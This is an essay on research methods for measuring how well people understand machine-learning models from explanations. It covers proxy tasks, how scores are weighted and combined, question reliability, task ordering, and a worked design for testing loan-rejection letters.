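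Interactivity clearly raised the total score, but the total doesn't show what people had learned. Seven of the 12 questions asked what a change would do, and an interactive interface lets people try changes out. The paper describes participants "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If the interface was still open, people could have entered the applicant's details and read off the answer. Separate scores for each type of question would at least show whether people improved only on questions about changes.

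The total is also hard to compare with guessing, because the questions had different numbers of options. If all the counterfactual questions had two options, like the published example, guessing would give between 4.3 and 4.7 correct answers. The control group may therefore have scored 4.6 by guessing alone.

The paper reports an advantage of 2.1 questions for interactive interfaces and 1.1 for white-box interfaces. Its published coefficients imply that both figures count the control group as if it had used the static black-box interface. Without the control group, the advantages are about 1.6 and 0.7 questions.

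Wang and Yin wrote the questionnaire that the restaurant study later used as a template. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In another, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover. Participants saw either no explanation or one of four kinds: the overall importance of each feature, each feature's contribution to one prediction, similar past cases, or a counterfactual. After 32 cases, they answered questions about the model.

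Some questions asked which feature had the most or least influence, or how changing one feature would affect the prediction. Others tested simulation, counterfactual thinking and error detection.

The effects of the explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. The researchers wanted explanations to improve people's understanding, make them aware of the model's uncertainty, and lead them to trust it appropriately. On the forest task, many explanations did none of these. On the reoffending task, feature contributions did best. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a longer version with three experiments, found that feature contributions kept this advantage on familiar topics even when the model was complex.

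Later papers summarise the gains in understanding differently. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, credit explanations of individual predictions, while Waterschoot and colleagues credit counterfactuals and charts of feature importance. Designers can't tell from either summary which questions people got better at answering.

Researchers also changed the mix of questions when they borrowed the questionnaire:

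| Study | Influence of features | Counterfactual | Simulation | Error detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Papantonis and Belle | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Waterschoot and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A score of 70% therefore means something different in each study, even before considering how hard the questions were.

Papantonis and Belle found that SHAP explanations improved objective understanding of a model that predicts salaries. However, two of their design choices favoured the explanations. The participants who received explanations saw charts of how much each feature mattered, and three of the nine questions were about how much features mattered. These participants also had to pass a short quiz on reading the charts to stay in the sample, while the other groups did not.

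### An average depends on its ingredients

Suppose a researcher tests two explanations, X and Y, on three tasks with equal numbers of questions.

| | Simulation | Counterfactual | Error detection | Average of all three | Average without counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | **0.80** | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0.70 | **0.80** |
| Y | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.75 | **0.72** | 0.73 |

Y has the higher average score across all three tasks, but X has the higher average if the researcher leaves out the counterfactual questions, even though the explanations and their users are the same.

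The number of questions for each task has the same effect. If *w* is the share of questions that are counterfactual and the rest are split evenly between the other two tasks, X scores 0.80 − 0.30*w* and Y scores 0.725 − 0.025*w*, so Y scores higher once *w* is above about 27%. On a 20-question test, X leads by two percentage points if four questions are counterfactual, and Y leads by just under one if six are.

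Asking equal numbers of questions doesn't give the tasks equal influence on how participants rank, either. In the restaurant experiment, people differed most on the counterfactual questions, which made up about 48% of the summed variances of the three task scores. Error detection made up only 18%. A ranking by average score would therefore depend mostly on the counterfactual and simulation questions.

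Averaging scores across tasks is reasonable when the weights reflect how often users will face each task. If users will need to predict an output four times as often as they need to change one, simulation should count four times as much. Researchers rarely know these frequencies, and weighting the tasks equally assumes that users face each one equally often. Reporting the score for each task lets readers apply their own weights.

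### Several tasks or one

One reason to use several tasks is that any single task may happen to suit one explanation. The prototype explanations, for example, came last on a simulation test but first on a counterfactual test. Using several tasks also covers more of what people mean by understanding. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation test covers only one part of it.

But a mix of tasks protects against this only if the questions favour different explanations. In the salary study, a third of the questions matched the charts in the explanation, and more questions about feature importance would have made the problem worse. A reasonable argument for using a single preregistered task is that one task is easier to check for bias than five.

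Using one task also leaves time for more questions of the same kind. The six restaurant questions took people about seven minutes, enough time for nearly eight simulation questions. Using one task would also reduce the number of statistical comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, the nine possible comparisons in the restaurant experiment would have a 37% chance of producing at least one result with p < .05, assuming they were independent. Studies that used the same task would also be easier to compare.

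A precise measurement doesn't help if the task measures the wrong thing. For example, eight simulation questions would not reveal that users of X get stuck when they have to change the output. Studies also aren't comparable just because their tasks have the same name, since one simulation test may leave the explanation on the screen while another removes it.

Researchers can preregister more than one task. Instead of averaging all six answers, Waterschoot and colleagues could have named one task as the main measure in advance and treated the other two as secondary. This seems the better compromise for most studies that compare explanations, because it gives one clear test of the explanation while the other tasks can still expose a weakness.

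Researchers can also use several tasks without combining their scores, as *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* does. It tests understanding with five-option questions about how the model behaves in particular regions, and uses six-option questions to test whether users know where the model goes badly wrong. Averaging the scores would obscure the difference between knowing what a model does and knowing where not to trust it.

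### How many questions each task needs

A two-question test gives little information about an individual. Someone with a 75% chance of answering each question correctly will get both right 56% of the time, and someone with a 50% chance will get both right 25% of the time. The standard error of the first person's score is 31 percentage points with two questions and 10 points with 20 questions, the number of test graphs Baer and colleagues used.

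Psychologists describe this problem with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people rather than from luck. If answers to questions of the same kind have an average correlation of *r*, the reliability of a score based on *n* questions is

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the two questions of each kind were equally hard, the published spread of the restaurant scores implies that *r* was about 0.4 for simulation and counterfactual questions and about 0.1 for error detection. The reliability of each two-question score would then be about 0.57 for simulation and counterfactuals, and 0.18 for error detection. To reach 0.8, a common target, a test would need six simulation questions, six counterfactual questions and 36 error-detection questions.

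The last number is a rough estimate, but error detection probably does need more questions. Most people got both questions right, so there was little variation to measure. Response bias may have made this worse, because if one output was right and the other wrong, someone who tended to answer "correct" would get the first question right and the second wrong.

Better questions can partly make up for having fewer of them. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) describes a questionnaire about a model that detects students "gaming the system", or exploiting educational software instead of learning from it. Participants predict whether the model would flag a series of actions. If they answer yes, they must also say which of the model's patterns the actions match, so guessing yes correctly isn't enough.

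More questions per person help much less when the aim is to compare groups. Answers from the same person overlap, and for this purpose *n* answers are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.4, two answers are worth 1.4 and eight are worth 2.1. However many questions a person answers, the total can't exceed 2.5. A researcher who wants to know which explanation is better should therefore usually recruit more people, while one who wants to know which users need more training should ask each of them more questions. Comparing groups still requires enough different questions that one odd item can't decide the result.

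### Do the tasks measure one ability?

If the same people do well on every task, the tasks may all depend on one general ability, and averaging the scores makes sense. If success on one task is only weakly related to success on another, the average combines separate skills.

Waterschoot and colleagues don't report correlations between their tasks, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. If the three task scores had been uncorrelated, the average of all six answers would have had a standard deviation of about 0.20. It was 0.25, which implies an average correlation of about 0.26 between tasks.

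That seems low, but unreliable scores can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same ability. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(*R*₁*R*₂).

With reliabilities of 0.57 and 0.18, simulation and error-detection scores would correlate at only about 0.32 even if both measured exactly the same ability. Correcting for unreliability across all three tasks raises the average correlation from 0.26 to nearly 0.6, which would suggest that the tasks overlap considerably but aren't interchangeable. This estimate depends on rounded figures and on error-detection scores that mostly reflect luck, so a longer test could easily give a different result.

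Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the tasks rank explanations in the same order. Suppose a chart adds ten points to everyone's counterfactual score and nothing to their simulation score. People who are good at one task are still good at the other, so the correlation within each group stays the same, but the chart looks useful on only one task. Only a test for a task-by-explanation interaction would show this difference.

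### Varying the order

Researchers have reason to vary the order of the tasks because of practice and tiredness, and also because participants learn about the model from some of the questions. A counterfactual question usually shows the model's output for an input, which gives participants another worked example to use in later simulation questions.

With three tasks, researchers can assign equal numbers of people to each of the six possible orders. A cheaper plan uses three orders:

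1. simulation, counterfactual, error detection
2. counterfactual, error detection, simulation
3. error detection, simulation, counterfactual

Each task appears once in each position, but counterfactual questions come straight after simulation in two of the three orders and never straight after error detection. Researchers using this plan therefore can't separate the effect of a task's position from the effect of what came before it. Using all six possible orders lets them separate the two.

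Varying the task order balances order effects across the sample but doesn't remove them. Researchers can check how much these effects matter by comparing results from each person's first task only, although this uses only a third of the data.

### What a mix of proxy tasks can miss

Simulation, counterfactual and error-detection questions all direct people's attention to the model, but real decisions may not. The full results of the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues show how much this difference can matter.

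The prediction task had 183 participants and the decision task had 102, of whom 65 saw both the AI's advice and an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations saw similar meals for half of the questions and lists of ingredients for the other half. The AI judged 75% of the meals correctly.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI, all meals | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI, faulty explanations | 40% | 41% |
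| Making the decision, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision, AI wrong | **63%** | **48%** |
| Trusted this AI more, prediction task | **58%** | 42% |
| Trusted this AI more, decision task | 35% | **65%** |

(The first four rows show the share of correct answers, and the last two show which AI people chose when asked to compare them.)

Results from the prediction task did not suggest that similar meals would help people resist bad advice. Similar meals had a 15-point advantage in the decision task but a one-point disadvantage on the prediction questions with faulty explanations, and the difference between these results is about two and a half times its standard error. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

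Overall accuracy in the decision task would not have shown the advantage either. It was about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists, because the AI was usually right. Even a realistic task therefore needs separate scores for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

An error-detection task might have come closer, since it also asks people to question the AI's answer. But it tells them to look for mistakes, whereas a person deciding about a meal may simply accept the advice. Attention may also have affected the results of a smaller study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which 11 people thought aloud while making the same decisions. Eight of them preferred the AI that showed similar meals, as most people had in the prediction experiment, but most people who made decisions silently had preferred ingredient lists. The researchers suspect that talking made participants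 think harder about the explanations. The small sample makes this tentative, but it is a reason to be careful about expecting more proxy tasks to make the results more realistic.

The decision task still differed from real use because online workers judged photographs of food they would never eat. The two experiments also used different people and slightly different explanations, and participants in the prediction task saw the true fat content. Attention may therefore not explain the whole difference.

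Buçinca and colleagues recognise that researchers avoid realistic experiments partly because they take more time and money. In the survey by Rong and colleagues, only five of the 25 studies listed as measuring objective understanding are also listed as measuring how well people and AI performed together.

### Starting from what the user must do

Chen and colleagues, in their analysis of what explanations can teach people, point out that different users need to understand different things. This suggests where to begin:

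| User | What they need to do | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor or loan officer | Make good decisions with the model's help | Real decisions, with right and wrong advice scored separately |
| Rejected loan applicant | Get approved next time, or appeal | Counterfactual task, or error detection if an appeal is the aim |
| Developer | Find where the model fails | Error detection, where "correct" means true of the world |
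| Auditor | Check whether the model follows the law | Detection of forbidden features or unfair outputs |

Chen and colleagues describe the users' needs, and the tests in the last column follow from those needs. Simulation isn't the main test for any of these users, but it can help show why someone failed at another task.

Suppose a lender has to choose between two letters for rejected applicants. One lists the features that counted most against the applicant, and the other describes one change that would have led to approval. The lender could test them as follows:

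1. **Describe the real task.** Applicants have to find a change that would get their loan approved, with the letter in front of them. The letter should therefore stay visible during the test.

2. **Turn that task into the main measure.** Participants edit an application, and the model determines whether the edit works. They can change the size of the loan but not the applicant's age.

3. **Write questions from the model, not from the letters.** The second letter gives away one successful change, so the test should include applicants who can't make that change. It should also include cases that expose likely mistakes, such as the belief that a higher income always leads to approval.

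4. **Add another task only for a specific reason.** If the lender's records are sometimes wrong, applicants also need to recognise when to appeal. An error-detection task can test this, with enough correct records among the wrong ones to catch people who would always appeal.

5. **Settle the numbers and the analysis in advance.** If about 70% of edits succeed, detecting a ten-point difference between the letters takes about 330 independent answers for each letter. With six questions per person and *r* = 0.4, that means about 165 people per letter. A group without a letter shows whether either one helps. The lender should vary the task order and preregister the main comparison.

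6. **Report each task separately.** Readers need the accuracy, number of questions, chance level, spread and response time for each task, as well as the correlations between tasks and the questions themselves. If an explanation only approximates the model, researchers should report how often people's answers match the model and how often they match the explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of agreement when they define simulation.

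7. **Check the winner in real use.** The lender can randomly send each letter to some of its rejected applicants and count how many of them reapply and get approved.
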